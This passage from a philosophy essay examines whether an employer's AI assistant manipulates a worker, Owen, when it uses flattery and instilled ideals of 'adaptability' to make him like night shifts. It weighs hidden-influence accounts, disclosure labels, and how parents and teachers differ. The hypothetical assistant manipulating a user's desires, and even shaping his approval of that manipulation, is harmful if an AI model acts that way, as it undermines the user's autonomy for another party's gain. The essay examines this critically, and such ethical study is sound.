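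That seems right, because Owen directs the change much as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie the knots. He can also accept the true explanation of his preference. If he learns that flattery produced it, he can say that he asked for this. The discovery might stop the flattery from working, and he would then need another method, but the plan would still be his. People often want to change for their own purposes. Ashton and Franklin mention the psychologist Brian Little's story of an introverted professor who adopts an extraverted manner to teach well.

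Owen asked only to like working nights, however. If the assistant gets him there by convincing him that day workers are soft, it also gives him a contempt for his colleagues that he never wanted. He may also change his mind. Ulysses told his crew in advance to ignore his pleas to be untied, but Owen gave the assistant no such order, so if in March he asks it to stop, it should.

Owen's reason for asking also matters. If he asked because he wants to spend more time with his wife, he probably meets Colburn's condition of thinking well of the character he is trying to acquire. But if he asked only because his manager had hinted that people who complained about working nights would lose their jobs, his request would be weak evidence of what he values.

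### When the persuader supplies the ideal

In the hardest case, Owen sees that his liking for days doesn't match the adaptable person he wants to be, and he deliberately changes it. By the "behind the back" criterion, he has planned his new preference, even though the company deliberately instilled the second-order desire that made him do it.

Elster claims that character planning needn't make people less autonomous than they were. That may well be true of Owen from the day he started training himself. But if he lost any autonomy, he lost it over the preceding months, while the assistant was teaching him what to admire. To judge whether he became less autonomous, we should compare him with how he was before he received the first message.

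Whether such cases matter depends partly on how easily persuaders can produce them. Ashton and Franklin hold that people's preferences about their preferences are more stable than their other preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. If they are right, months of messages might not be enough to change someone's preferences about their preferences. The large persuasion experiments don't settle this, since they measured opinions and donations, not what people wanted to want.

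Many writers say that serving someone's interests means satisfying the preferences they would have with full information and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues point out that this standard depends on preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and would not want a calm, well-informed version of themselves to decide for them. So if the assistant did change which of his own preferences Owen respects, it would also change what it means to act in his interests.

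Colburn would look at where the ideal came from, as he would with the journalist's contempt for ambition, and might call Owen's preference adaptive. The word is an odd fit, since every shift was open to Owen, but Colburn is right to look further back. We should ask whether Owen could still admire adaptable people after learning that the company chose this ideal for him because it had night shifts to fill.

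Owen might still approve of the desire after discovering that the assistant instilled it. Many people know they owe their ideals to a priest or a sergeant who had something to gain, and are grateful. But the assistant could also have prepared Owen for the discovery by teaching him that adaptable people don't resent being shaped, in which case it would have instilled his approval too.

That would make disclosure useless only if the assistant had changed nearly everything about Owen. Philosophers who write about free will imagine such cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. It describes this as the radical reprogramming of all or most of someone's mental states and distinguishes it from ordinary tactics such as nagging. Owen has changed far less. He still cares about his friends, whom he now sees only on Sundays, and still dislikes being used. If he learns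 what the company did, judges his new ideal by these older concerns and keeps it, there is fairly good reason to treat the ideal as his own. That reason is weaker the more of his other values the assistant has changed.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether Owen knows what the assistant is doing. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially influential. In the definition Klenk quotes from them, the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar don't require manipulation to be hidden, and Ashton and Franklin agree with them.

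The hidden-influence view explains why subliminal advertising seems such a clear case of manipulation, and why people who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel tricked. It explains guilt trips and nagging less well, because these are hard to miss. In an example that Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

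A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that the daughter could weigh her father's behaviour like any other fact. On this view, she gave in to a bad reason if she could have resisted, and he coerced her if she couldn't. But even if she could have resisted and knew the reason was bad, the guilt may still have worn her down, and it seems natural to call that manipulation.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman appeals to two customers' pride in the same way and only one sees through it, then on this view he has manipulated only the other. Klenk fears that victims would then seem at fault for not noticing, and that governments would educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

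This objection isn't decisive. One can say that the salesman tried to manipulate both customers but succeeded with only one, just as a liar may fail to deceive. Saying this doesn't require blaming the customer who was fooled.

A better argument against the hidden-influence view is that an influence can work even on people who see through it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. The advertisements may only have reminded her of a question she had good reason to reconsider, in which case it isn't obvious that anyone manipulated her. But if she doubts her decision merely because she has seen so many pictures of babies, her expertise hasn't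 protected her from manipulation.

The dispute matters when a company has to decide what to disclose. Suppose Owen's company adds a line to each flattering message saying that the message is meant to make him like night work. On the hidden-influence view, this ends the manipulation if he reads and understands it. Even a notice in the app's settings might be enough, because the definition depends on whether he could easily have become aware of the influence. If Benn and Lazar are right, the flattery may still manipulate him after he reads the notice, and the company should change the messages. A regulator who accepted the hidden-influence view could be satisfied with labels, but one who agreed with Benn and Lazar might have to forbid some methods even when companies label them.

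The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Radim Belohrad the intermediate view that the influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is hidden. This fits Owen well if he reads every compliment but takes it for friendliness. He wouldn't think of resisting the compliments until he knew what they were for.

Benn and Lazar seem to be right that knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working. In the experiments on AI literacy, warnings made people harder to persuade, so a label would probably weaken the flattery, but it might not remove the effect. Disclosure is still necessary for consent. The button lets Owen refuse a night shift, but to refuse the flattery itself, he would have to know about it before the first message arrived.

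### Parents and teachers

If a desire were defective whenever somebody else had deliberately instilled it, hardly anyone would have sound desires. Parents try hard to make their children like vegetables, books and other people. Many adults are glad their parents did, and would do the same with their own children.

One possible reply is that children will acquire desires from somebody, so their parents may as well choose good ones. But Owen's company could similarly argue that its rota has to list one of the shifts first, and that workers will be slightly more likely to choose whichever shift is listed first.

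The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. But nobody would object if he deliberately bumped a child away from the closing door. The fact that we can't avoid influencing people therefore doesn't settle whether a particular deliberate influence is acceptable.

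Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate their children. A father who turns toothbrushing into a race cares about his daughter's teeth, but he isn't trying to show her why teeth matter. Klenk suspects that this is often permissible with young children because they can't yet grasp reasons well enough. That justification weakens as children grow up, and a company can't use it to defend manipulating adult workers.

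Teachers also instil desires in people who can grasp reasons, and Elster left open how the music teacher differs from the landowners' preacher. Dworkin's contrast between influences that subvert people's critical faculties and those that improve them suggests an answer. A pupil who has learned to follow a fugue can hear more in it, including what is wrong with a dull one. If she later gives up Bach for jazz, she can still use that skill. A girl who has learned to feel ashamed when she imagines owning a field finds it harder to consider whether she would like one.

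Most teaching does some of each. A choirmaster may train a boy's ear and also make him despise pop music, so that he never listens to it closely enough to find out whether he likes it. We could reasonably say that the boy learned to love choral music and that the choirmaster manipulated him into despising pop.

By this standard, the assistant taught Owen something when it told him about the pay and the bus. Its flattery taught him nothing about night work, but he could still find out for himself. The ideal of adaptability could do more harm than the flattery, because if Owen comes to see every wish of his own as a failure to adapt, he will struggle to notice when a shift doesn't suit him.
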